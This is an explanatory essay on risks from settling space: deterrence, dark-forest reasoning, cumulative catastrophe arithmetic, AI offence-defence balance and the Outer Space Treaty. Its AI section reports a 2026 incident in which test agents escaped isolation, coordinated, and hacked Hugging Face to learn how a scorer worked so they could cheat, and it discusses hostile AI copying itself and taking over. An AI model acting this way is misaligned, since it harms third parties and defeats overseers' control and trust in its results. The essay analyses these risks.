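*Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* goes further than Deudney. It claims that Earth and Mars would develop different technologies and lose track of each other's weapons until one of them was certain to strike. The first steps are plausible, but they do not make a strike certain. The United States and the Soviet Union also hid weapons from each other, and neither attacked, because each expected retaliation. Two planets with hidden bases elsewhere in the Solar System could deter each other in the same way.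 An asteroid attack would also be visible for months or years, so it would be hard to hide who sent it.

Distance matters much less inside the Solar System. A signal between Earth and Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes, and Ćirković calls delays of minutes or hours trivial. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can function if messages take up to three months each way. Light crosses the whole planetary system in hours, so a common government, or at least regular inspection, would be feasible there. Neither would be feasible even at the nearest star. Torres's argument is therefore much weaker for Mars than for other stars, although Mars is where settlers might first need an answer to it.

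Gottlieb says that we must compare any new danger with what would happen if nobody left Earth. People will develop biological enhancement and advanced AI in either case, and isolated laboratories in space might make the work safer. Defences spread around the Solar System could also reach more asteroids, and sooner, than defences launched only from Earth. This is a good reply about natural impacts, but the same network would give several governments tugs they could use against each other. Gottlieb concedes that a war fought with asteroids between estranged worlds may be a real danger. If pressed, he would still favour settling space, though without much confidence.

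Roy argues that giving up space settlement would not remove the threat of nuclear war, which Deudney links to the use of space because missiles pass through it. Aircraft, cruise missiles and torpedoes can also deliver nuclear weapons. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, accepts that some of the dangers Deudney describes are real but argues that suitable institutions could reduce many of them.

### The dark forest

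In Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, the universe resembles a dark forest full of armed hunters. Every civilisation hides, and destroys any other it finds. Some people offer this to explain why nobody has detected aliens, though National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?* reports that experts consider it one of the less likely explanations.

Liu's characters derive the idea from two axioms: civilisations want above all to survive, and they keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same. *Dark Forest Theory*, an essay that turns the idea into a mathematical model, shows that these are not enough. Civilisations could satisfy both and still live in peace if they could check each other's intentions or enforce agreements. The essay adds five conditions:

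- No authority can enforce agreements.
- Nobody can verify anybody else's intentions.
- Light lag makes communication slow.
- A weak civilisation may become powerful before its neighbours notice.
- Striking first improves the chance of survival.

Even then, the case for hiding is much stronger than the case for attacking. Hiding makes sense if some civilisations are hostile and broadcasting makes discovery more likely. Suppose broadcasting raises the chance of discovery by 10 percentage points, a tenth of civilisations attack whatever they find, and 90 per cent of attacks succeed. The expected loss from broadcasting is then 0.9 per cent of everything a civilisation has, which is probably more than it could hope to gain from a conversation.

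Attacking makes sense only if strikes usually succeed. The essay's rule for striking resembles p > c + r, but r is now the chance that the strike fails and provokes a reply. If a tenth of civilisations are hostile and a strike uses negligible resources, attacking is the only rational choice when more than 90 per cent of strikes succeed. Between 45 and 90 per cent, mutual restraint is possible, but attacking is the safer choice for a civilisation that cannot tell what the other will do. Below 45 per cent, restraint is the safer choice.

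Defence dominance removes the fifth condition. If strikes almost never succeed, attacking wastes resources and makes an enemy. Hiding loses most of its value too. With a success rate of 1 per cent, the expected loss from the broadcast in the example is only 0.01 per cent of what is at stake, and trade or shared knowledge could easily be worth more. A civilisation that put an unlimited value on survival would still hide. The forest would therefore be much less dangerous among civilisations made of moving habitats than among those that live on planets.

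In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, Noah Smith doubts another assumption that Liu's story requires, that civilisations are naturally hidden. The signs of life on Earth and the waste heat of collectors around a star support him, since both are visible from far away. Firing might also reveal an attacker to third parties, which would raise its risk of retaliation.

Settlements founded from Earth could hardly hide from one another, because each would know where the others had gone. A settlement that wanted to hide would have to move again in secret, and its neighbours might take the move as preparation for an attack.

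## How risk adds up across many independent settlements

A settlement could release a galactic weapon out of fear, hatred, pity or carelessness. With enough settlements, even a very rare decision or accident will probably happen somewhere, and one would be enough to cause a disaster. Stone concludes that if galactic risks are possible, the chance that somebody eventually causes a disaster is close to 100 per cent, however peaceful most settlements are.

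### Stone's arithmetic

Stone makes this point with a graph, but the calculation behind it is simple. Suppose each settled star system has the same chance p of starting a galactic disaster in any century. Over T centuries, N independent systems have N × T opportunities to start one, and the civilisation has to get through all of them:

chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^(N×T)

The table applies the formula when p is one in a billion, which would make each system extremely safe.

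| Independent systems | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 100 million | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% |

A hundred million systems is only about one in 2,500 of the Milky Way's stars. To keep their combined chance of disaster below 1 per cent for a million years, p would have to be below one in 100 trillion (10⁻¹⁴).

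The result depends heavily on the number of independent actors. In the version of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* posted on the forum LessWrong, Stone writes of hundreds of thousands of actors in the summary and hundreds of millions of star systems later. In the table, the smaller number gives a result of a million years and the larger gives a thousand.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who commented on a draft of the essay, thinks it makes more sense to count governments than people. A well-governed system need not be as dangerous as its most reckless citizen, so doubling its population might not double the risk. If any individual could start a disaster, the risk would be far higher. With ten billion people in each of 100 million systems, a one in 10¹⁸ chance per person per century would give a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a century.

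The formula gives the chance that somebody has started a disaster, not the chance that everyone is dead. Vacuum decay could take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could take a million years. One reader of the essay, Jelle Donders, hoped that settlers leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate fast enough to be safe from each other's disasters. Another, Dan Keys, pointed out that speeds do not simply add together. Two ships that leave home in opposite directions at 0.7c move apart at 0.94c as measured from either ship, so a signal or a bubble of new vacuum from one can still catch the other. Only the expansion of the universe could eventually put them out of each other's reach.

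### Whether the weapon exists and can be stopped

Stone's figure of nearly 100 per cent applies only if galactic weapons are possible. Let q be the chance that they are, and s the share of attempts that defenders stop. The formula then becomes:

chance of disaster = q × [1 − (1 − p(1 − s))^(N×T)]

If q, the probability that the weapon exists, is 50 per cent and defenders stop 999 attempts in 1,000, the 63 per cent chance of disaster for 100 million systems over 1,000 years falls to 0.05 per cent. If the weapon does exist and nothing else changes, stopping most attempts only delays disaster. However much time passes, the overall chance of disaster can never rise above q.

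On 29 June 2025, Lukas Finnveden, who researches risks from AI, disputed both numbers in a detailed comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. He put the chance that space warfare is offence dominant below 50 per cent because, as Millidge later argued, a distant target can avoid an attack by moving unpredictably. This defence does not help people on a planet, and Finnveden added that it was only one argument and that he was not very confident.

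Finnveden also doubted that self-replicating probes could end an advanced civilisation. The scenario Stone borrowed from Stross is about killing societies before they become advanced. An advanced society could watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they grew dangerous, which would raise s considerably if the society also watched the empty stars nearby.

He was more worried about vacuum decay, which he counted separately from ordinary warfare. Stone had based the 50 per cent estimate on a survey, but Finnveden noted that the survey question was whether vacuum decay is possible in principle. The respondents thought it much less likely that technology could trigger vacuum decay. Stone replied that arbitrarily advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden answered that physicists can predict how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but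 nobody could ever make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. Finnveden's reply is convincing, because a lower-energy vacuum may exist even if the energy and equipment available in a galaxy could not be used to reach it.

Stone said in a comment that "probably" in the essay's title meant just over 50 per cent. That is well below the roughly 90 per cent implied by Stone's separate estimates for self-replicating machines, vacuum decay and strange matter. The lower figure makes sense only if Stone gives settlers a fair chance of preventing an attack, or does not fully trust the separate estimates.

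### Chances that are not independent

Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the outcomes in different systems are independent. Another reader, Michael St Jules, suspected that Stone was treating them as more independent than they are. He compared the problem to tossing a coin that may be fair or may have heads on both sides, where tails means disaster. Each toss that lands heads makes it more likely that the coin has two heads.

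Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that galactic weapons are possible, and that if they are, 100 million systems each have a one in a billion chance of using one in any century. After 1,000 years without a disaster, the chance that the weapons are possible falls to 27 per cent. After 10,000 years it falls below 0.01 per cent. (Survivors always find that they have survived, so philosophers disagree about how much such evidence is worth.)

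Stone replied that a galactic civilisation needs a coin that always lands heads, and could not tell it from one that lands heads 99.9999999 per cent of the time. But in a galaxy of 100 million systems, the second coin would probably land tails within a couple of thousand years, so a civilisation that had lasted 10,000 years would have good evidence that its coin was not that one. It would have almost no evidence against a one in 100 trillion chance of tails, which would still be dangerous over a billion years.

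Systems may also resemble one another because they share a history, a set of laws or the same software. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that they all share a flaw, and that they are perfectly safe without it. The flaw would give each system a one in a million chance of starting a disaster in any century. The average value of p is still one in a billion. But the chance of disaster over 1,000 years is only about 0.1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for independent systems, because disaster is possible only if the flaw exists.

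This suggests that settlements would be safer if they were more alike, as long as what they had in common was safe. One reader who made this point worried that uniformity would be bad for freedom and for the variety of ways people could flourish. It would also expose every settlement to the same mistake, which matters more for dangers that would otherwise stay local.

A LessWrong reader went further and argued that a superintelligent AI would govern all the settlements long before anyone founded a civilisation among the stars, leaving only one independent actor. Stone replied that the first interstellar mission could leave before such an AI existed and start an expansion that nobody controlled. Stone accepted that later, faster ships could probably catch up with it, though the settlers might not want to be governed.

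### Whether the risk can fall

Stone says that any chance above zero will eventually add up to near certainty. That is true if the chance stays the same, but not if it falls fast enough. If the total risk is r₁ in the first century, r₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is:

chance of survival = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

This product stays above zero if every risk is below 100 per cent and r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … has a finite total. Suppose the risk for the whole civilisation is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that. The risks then add up to 20 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent.

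A slower fall in risk may not be enough. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first century, 10/2 per cent in the second, 10/3 per cent in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, so disaster is eventually certain. The civilisation would still have about a 19 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

Ord thinks that humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling by a constant fraction each century, and that we might have to make this a permanent priority. Expansion makes this harder, because each new system adds to the total risk. If the number of systems doubles every century, the risk from each one has to fall by three-quarters per century for the total to halve.

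After 3,000 years of halving, the total risk would be about one in ten billion per century. Divided among 100 million systems, that is about one in 10¹⁸ for each. Ord doubts that anyone could get the risk per system down to even one in ten trillion, the level at which 100 billion systems would have a combined risk of about 1 per cent per century. But the risk need not keep falling for ever, because if it levelled off after those 3,000 years, it would add up to only about 0.1 per cent over the next billion years.

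Nobody knows whether p would rise or fall. Better knowledge and steadier governments could reduce it. Cheaper energy and more capable machines could increase it by making the weapons available to more people. Stone's formula holds p constant, which assumes that these influences cancel out.

### Weapons that destroy only one settlement

More settlements make a civilisation safer against a weapon that ruins one planet or one star system. If each settlement independently has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given century, the chance that two settlements are both destroyed in that century is 1 per cent, and the chance that six are all destroyed is one in a million. At that rate, a civilisation of 100 million systems would lose about ten million every century, which would be horrific, but the survivors could resettle what was lost.

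Ord points out that the number of settlements needs to grow only very slowly for such a civilisation to have a chance of lasting for ever. In this example, it could have two settlements after ten centuries, four after 100 and six after 1,000. The risk of losing all of them would be one in 100 in the tenth century, one in 10,000 in the hundredth and one in a million in the thousandth, and the sum of these risks over all future centuries would be finite.

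In a second comment, Ord combined the two kinds of danger by supposing that each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can rebuild any lost planet, so the civilisation ends only if all the planets destroy themselves in the same century or one destroys them all.

| Settled planets | All planets destroy themselves | One planet destroys everything | Total risk per century |
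|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | almost none | 63% | 63% |

The risk is lowest with six planets, and with about 105,000 it is as high as with one. Ord calls the model overly simple and the numbers arbitrary, but reducing the galactic risk from one in a million to one in a billion only raises the best number of planets from six to nine. A civilisation that cared only about safety would therefore want a few backups, and very few reasonable values for the risks would justify filling a galaxy. People may want to settle more worlds for other reasons.

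But local disasters might not be independent. An attacker might target every settlement, and a war between two settlements could draw in others. Spreading across six planets around one star would add little protection against a weapon that could reach all six.

### The vulnerable world and the unilateralist's curse

Stone's argument extends one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made about Earth. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been useful or have done both good and harm, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from common materials.

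Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people change how the world is governed. States cannot now reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes, and the world has no reliable way to solve its largest problems of cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

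Governments on one planet could try to improve policing and cooperation. Settlements around different stars would find both much harder because messages would take years to travel between them, and their people's motives might vary more than anyone's do today. But far fewer inventions could make a galaxy vulnerable in Stone's sense than could make Earth vulnerable in Bostrom's. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. A technology that did that much harm to one planet, or even killed everyone on it, would leave the other settlements unharmed.

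The actor who causes the disaster may also mean well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take some action alone, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. A harmful action still happens if just one of them is optimistic enough to go ahead, so the outcome depends on whoever most overestimates the action's value.

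Suppose people's errors in judging a harmful action follow a bell curve, and the harm is twice the size of a typical error (two standard deviations). One person then has about a 2 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. Among 100 people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 90 per cent. Among 100 million independent settlements, the harm would have to be about 6.4 times a typical error to keep that chance down to 1 per cent.

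The curse applies to the motive Stone considers most likely, a wish to end suffering across the galaxy. Stone accepts that destroying everything could be better than unstoppable suffering on an astronomical scale. A settlement that agreed might misjudge conditions elsewhere, because its news from the far side of the galaxy would be tens of thousands of years old. It also could not consult distant settlements and get an answer in time to be useful.

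However, if better information halved the size of the errors made by the 100 people in the example, the chance that one of them would go ahead would fall from 90 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The curse therefore gives reason to expect more accidents among many settlements, but also to think that p could fall quickly as they learned.

### Whether settling space ends the time of perils

Many people who worry about human extinction hope the danger is temporary. On this view, humanity is passing through a "time of perils", and the risk will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. Settling other worlds is one change that might reduce the risk.

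Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much depends on this hope. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and argues that believing the risk of extinction is high usually weakens the case for trying to reduce it. For example, if the risk is 10 per cent in every century, humanity survives nine more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from the present century adds one century to that average. But if the risk falls to one in 100,000 per century after this one, removing the present risk adds about 10,000 centuries.

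A risk of about 10 per cent per century is not an unusual assumption. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that economists discount the future partly because everyone might be dead by then. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year for this risk, or about 10 per cent per century.

Thorstad doubts that settling space would reduce the risk enough to end the time of perils. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that even if many settlements remained vulnerable, not all of them would have to be. He argues that travel between worlds would take so long that war would be difficult and probably pointless. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight because they have so little to do with each other. He admits he does not know whether weapons that fire beams between stars are feasible. Such beams break no known law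 of physics, so distance gives planets less protection than he hoped.

Rendall's more original argument concerns dangers that spread as information, such as hostile AI software and destructive ideologies. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that some risks are almost completely correlated between planets, including AI that does not share human values and vacuum collapse. Rendall agrees about vacuum collapse but points out that a message can do harm only if someone receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and refuse contact with anyone else. Others might give up modern technology. Even if only a small share of settlements cut themselves off successfully, humanity could still have a very long future.

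One reader objected that a hostile AI would not need anyone to receive its messages, because it could hunt down the remaining settlements with machines, which would be easier to send than settlers. Rendall answered that the AI would need strange motives to bother, and that defenders would probably see the machines coming. The reader replied that an AI that wanted all the available matter for computing would have an ordinary reason to go everywhere. Isolation protects settlements well against ideas and software but does little against such machines, and settlers who had given up modern technology would be almost helpless against them.

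Other readers discussed whether a settlement could survive without Earth. A colony on another planet would need technology at least as good as today's to keep its people alive, and for a long time it might depend on parts made on Earth. One reply was that a colony could be useful without being fully independent, because it could outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then help resettle Earth.

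Rendall does not claim that people should settle space, and he allows that doing so might create worse risks than the present ones or spread suffering to many worlds. Stone's argument is a reason to take the possibility of worse risks seriously. Ord considers it more robust than arguments about wars in space, because opportunities for disaster grow with the number of systems even if nobody is hostile. He wrote that if 100 billion systems each ran the same risk, every century would contain 100 billion centuries' worth of it.

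Ord adds that, in the worst case, settling more systems might bring no expected benefit. Stone's formula shows how this could happen. If p never changes, 100 million systems would last on average about ten centuries before somebody starts a disaster, for a total of a billion centuries of life across them all. A single system whose star lasted for ever would have the same expected total, because it would face the risk only once each century.

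Stars do not last for ever, so some settlement would still be worthwhile. If every star lasted another 50 million centuries, roughly as long as the Sun, and p were one in a billion, the first 100 systems would provide more than 99 per cent of the expected total, and the next 100 million would add less than 1 per cent. If p were low enough, the additional systems would add much more, because they would have time to use their stars before anyone destroyed them.

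## Rival AI systems and unclaimed resources in space

Every independent actor adds a chance of disaster, but independent actors can also stop one another. This may matter for AI well before anyone settles another star, since several companies and governments could own very capable systems at the same time. If one system turned hostile, the others might combine against it, as states have often done against an aggressor. To succeed, the systems would need their owners' permission to act and enough resources to win.

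### Whether AI systems would check one another

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers defensive AIs that do what their owners want. Because the owners have to obey the law, their AIs do too, so a company's AI could not shut down a rival's system on suspicion. Perhaps only an official police AI could act without the owner's consent, and only after the hostile system had broken a law. Meanwhile, the hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked computers and hire people with stolen money. Defenders have lawful access to money, staff and help from the authorities, and the essay leaves open which side would have the advantage.

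Defenders can also use several safeguards in sequence. If an attack has to get past five, each of which misses one attack in five, and the misses are independent, only about one attack in 3,000 gets through. But a hostile AI may have several routes to power, such as hacking, engineered diseases or persuasion, and may need only one. With five routes and a 5 per cent chance of success on each, its overall chance is 23 per cent. More safeguards on four of the routes would not help if the fifth stayed open.

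An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself. An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how agents behave when one of them starts something it should not. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. Within three days, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 eventually took part.

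Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. They had worked out how to cheat but wrongly expected an automated scorer to catch them, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A few agents handed out work to hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results because the other agents would learn from them. Coordination was often poor. For example, one agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. OpenAI says it detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked out the remaining agents, and concedes that some earlier signs could have prompted a faster response.

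This is discouraging for anyone hoping that AI systems will restrain each other. At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

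The agents, however, were copies of two models from one company rather than rivals, and about 95 per cent were copies of the same model. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it had trained that model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Systems with different makers and owners might be much less likely to help one another. The evidence is more relevant to the danger, already noted for interceptors, of a defence whose parts all run the same software.

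The investigation also had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators had so much material that they relied on one of the two models involved to read most of it, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A reader suggested a simpler description, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found deception useful. The incident involved no weapons, mines or factories, and no long fight against a prepared opponent, so it is not evidence that AI agents could build a planet-destroying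 weapon or win a war.

### The minimum-defence rule

Even defenders willing to act could lose if they all stayed on Earth. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that companies, armies and governments may not want to settle space, or may lack the authority to. AIs that follow their instructions would then stay on Earth too. A hostile AI that escaped from Earth could gather energy and material without competition until it could build an enormous laser or divert a large asteroid, and Earth could no longer resist.

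The essay proposes a rule to prevent this. If gathering resources can give someone a decisive strategic advantage, defenders must mobilise enough resources to defeat any weapon that could be built from what they leave unclaimed. A second version of the rule applies the same reasoning to undiscovered science.

The cost ratio defined at the start gives the rule a number. Suppose defenders hold a share x of all the resources, an attacker can take the rest, and attacking costs k times as much as defending. The defenders are safe if k × x is at least 1 − x, which means:

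x ≥ 1/(1 + k)

| Cost ratio (k) | Share the defenders must hold |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |

Stone guesses that the ratio is about 5, and perhaps as high as 20, when two civilisations fight over energy after each has surrounded a star with solar collectors. But Stone thinks attack is more likely to have the advantage when the targets are people, because radiation spread over a wide area could kill them without destroying the collectors. An AI that does not need to protect anyone's body would have a large advantage in such a war. The upper rows of the table may be more relevant for defenders trying to keep humans alive.

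Taken literally, the rule is impossible to satisfy. Humanity uses about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, so k would have to be about 20 trillion for Earth to be safe today. The rule wrongly treats unclaimed resources as if the attacker already had them. An attacker first has to mine the material and build the collectors, which gives the defenders time to respond. They need to be able to find and stop a hostile project before it outgrows them, which may take far less than a fixed share of the Solar System.

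### Stopping a weapon while it is small

One reader of the essay thought that Earth would win such a conflict at first, because a thin, very wide laser array should be as fragile as a satellite. An AI on Earth might wreck it with a much cheaper projectile. The reader expected this advantage to fade, because far more energy is available in space than on Earth.

The reply is right about the early stages, but a laser weapon inside the Solar System could consist of many small lasers, one on each of the attacker's solar collectors. According to the formula for focusing a beam, a laser as far from Earth as the Sun is needs an opening only about 3 centimetres wide to keep its spot within Earth's disc. If each collector covered one square kilometre at Earth's distance from the Sun and turned a third of its sunlight into a beam, about 380 million of them would double the sunlight reaching Earth. A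 defender that might have stopped the attacker early on by destroying one factory would by then have to destroy hundreds of millions of targets.

The essay's author answered that a hostile AI could build farther out. Building there would slow an AI that relied on sunlight, which is about 900 times weaker at Neptune than at Earth. To get the same power at Neptune, it would need about 900 times as many collectors or another energy source, such as fusion.

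Defenders also have to notice the project. Stone suggests that a builder might pass it off as asteroid mining, or work on the far side of the Sun. Very thin collectors are nearly invisible from Earth when edge-on. Stone gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and not for long. Collectors have to face the Sun, so most could not stay edge-on to Earth throughout their orbits, and telescopes elsewhere in the Solar System could observe the area behind the Sun. Another reader objected that developing the machinery would take a larger joint effort than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to keep secret.

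The time the defenders have depends mostly on how fast the collectors multiply. By Stone's figures, the collectors' area grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five, doubling roughly every eight months. Somebody who noticed a 500-million-dollar project after four years would have to spend 40 billion dollars to catch up. A third reader thought the doubling time could be as short as a month. At that rate, an industry starting with a million tonnes of equipment could take Mercury apart in about four years.

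The next table starts with one square kilometre of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun and assumes that their area doubles at a steady rate. As before, the collectors turn a third of the light into useful power. The last column shows how much their area would grow during a ten-month flight to attack them, the same length as DART's flight.

| Doubling time | Until they match humanity's present power use | Until they catch as much sunlight as Earth | Growth during a ten-month flight |
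|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 31 years | 54 years | 1.3 times |
| 8 months | 10 years | 18 years | 2.4 times |
| 1 month | 15 months | 27 months | about 1,000 times |

If the number of targets doubled every eight months, a government that watched the sky would have years to react. If it doubled every month, the targets would multiply a thousandfold before a spacecraft launched from Earth could reach them. Defenders would then need lasers, or interceptors already stationed in space, and would have to mobilise some resources there in advance. The essay's conclusion therefore holds for fast growth, though for a different reason than its rule gives.

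Nobody knows which row is realistic. Stone expects a complete swarm of collectors to take between 20 and 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. A shortage of some rare material, such as one needed for computers, could slow the growth however capable the machines were.

### When a lead on Earth stops being decisive

Stone describes three stages at which one actor could take lasting control of the future. First, an actor might dominate Earth with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might dominate the Solar System with a swarm of solar collectors. If that doesn't happen either, someone might reach most of the galaxy's stars before everyone else. Stone guesses that competition on Earth will determine about 70 per cent of the long-term future and competition for the Sun's energy about 30 per cent, so the race to the stars will determine almost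 none of it.

The Sun matters so much because the leader on Earth could not use much more energy than the planet receives in sunlight without overheating it. A thousandth of the Sun's output would be about 20 billion times humanity's present power use. (Stone gives 700 million, which would be right only if the collectors wasted more than 95 per cent of the light.) Whoever controlled that much energy could also stop rivals from leaving for other stars, so Stone thinks an ambitious actor would try to capture the Sun's energy before trying to settle anywhere else.

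Growth by doubling turns a lead in time into a lead in size:

size advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If the number of collectors doubles every eight months, a one-year lead gives the leader 2.8 times as many as its rival, and a five-year lead gives it about 180 times as many. The advantage shrinks once the leader runs out of sunlight to claim. A rival could also shade the leader's collectors by building closer to the Sun. At half the distance, a collector needs a quarter of the area to catch the same light. Stone expects a race inwards that ends where the collectors overheat, so several owners might find it hard to share the Sun peacefully.

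The reader who suggested monthly doubling thought such a lead was unlikely. Machines that can build an industry in space can probably build one on Earth too, so every country that had them would be racing to grow. A year's delay would set a country back so far that no serious competitor would accept it. Stone replied that a weaker country might overtake the leader by moving into space while the others put everything into their rivalry on Earth.

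Another reader thought the leader might win on Earth before space mattered, because an economy run by machines could grow so much there. Stone was unsure about this, but accepted that a far more intelligent AI on Earth might defeat the owner of a swarm. A lead on Earth is therefore decisive unless the leader lets someone else build in space for long enough. The LessWrong essay gives a reason for allowing this that is plausible for a company or a police force, but less so for a government that already worries about rivals with rockets.

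### Competition that rewards expansion

If defenders did claim resources as fast as a hostile rival could, the race might use up much of what they were trying to protect. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, described how this could happen even without a war. His colonists send out "seeds", which settle new stars, build up resources there and launch seeds of their own. Nobody enforces property rights, and the first seed to land keeps the star. He measures their success by:

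growth per generation = seeds launched / seeds needed for one to survive

Suppose a colony waits 100 years and launches 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 survives. Its growth, the number of surviving seeds per colony, is 10. If resources double every ten years, a more impatient colony could launch 100 seeds about 33 years earlier, and one would still survive on average. If each flight takes 100 years, the impatient colonists are a whole generation ahead after six flights. They therefore reach the frontier first, even if almost everyone else would have preferred to stay longer. Hanson concludes that growth at the edge falls to one, with nearly all the seeds dying on the way.

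The result depends on many generations of colonists with differing habits and nobody to restrain them. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. *Space races* adds that his colonists make short journeys, so selection acts over many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's long-range probes would go through only a few generations and face much less pressure to burn everything, although rivals within a civilisation might still push it to move quickly.

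In *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that discussions of such races often confuse. In an ordinary race or arms race, everyone would be better off going slower, so everyone has a reason to agree on limits. Even an AI that wants only paperclips has this reason, because it needs matter left over to make them. The second problem is that some actors, which Carlsmith calls locusts, might value expansion for its own sake. He imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. No agreement could satisfy both them and anyone who wanted to use the galaxy.

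Locusts would also benefit from an arms race, and would have no fragile humans to protect. The harm they could do depends partly on whether they could take settled territory by force. Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that defence dominates in space.

A reader of the talk put the chance of this at about 80 per cent, arguing, much as Millidge does, that whoever reaches distant resources first can hold them with little effort. The reader concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value on average, but accepted that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they cannot dodge.

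The estimate of 20 per cent assumes that locusts gain almost nothing when defence dominates. But if first settlers keep what they take, a faster expander can claim most of the territory without attacking anyone. Suppose careful settlers travel at half the speed of light and leave 1,000 years before locusts who travel 1 per cent faster. The locusts overtake them after about 50,000 light years. They can then claim every star beyond that distance, and defence dominance would protect those claims too.

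Faster settlers have a much smaller advantage if everyone can travel at nearly the speed of light. Travelling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes three and a half times as much energy and saves only nine years over 1,000 light years. With a head start of about 900 years, careful settlers could reach anywhere in the Milky Way before faster rivals overtook them. Over a billion light years, they would need a head start of about nine million years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

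## Proposals for preventing such attacks

A head start helps careful settlers only if somebody can decide who leaves first and make everyone else wait. No institution has that power today. Proposals for preventing planet-destroying attacks range from a stronger United Nations to a superintelligent guard on every spacecraft. Most try to keep the weapons from being held by many independent actors, which is a premise of the argument for offence dominance. Existing law instead tries to restrict the weapons themselves.

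### What the law covers now

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around Earth, install them on celestial bodies, or station them anywhere else in space. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not stop nuclear missiles from passing through space on their way to a target, and it allows conventional weapons in orbit, such as Golden Dome's interceptors. It does not mention lasers, projectiles or redirected asteroids. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", but in 1948 a UN commission used the term to include any future weapon as destructive as an atomic bomb, so a lawyer could argue that Article IV bans a laser built to boil oceans. A laser built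 to launch spacecraft would be legal, even if it could do the same damage. Steering an asteroid at Earth would break the rule on peaceful use if asteroids count as celestial bodies, but owning a spacecraft able to steer one would not break that rule.

Enforcement is weak too. Members may visit one another's bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but they have no right to inspect spacecraft in orbit. Any member can also withdraw with a year's notice, so a government could secretly steer an asteroid for ten years and legally leave the treaty before the impact. The article also hinders one defence, because it bars states from stationing in space the nuclear explosives that Sagan and Ostro had in mind for deflecting asteroids.

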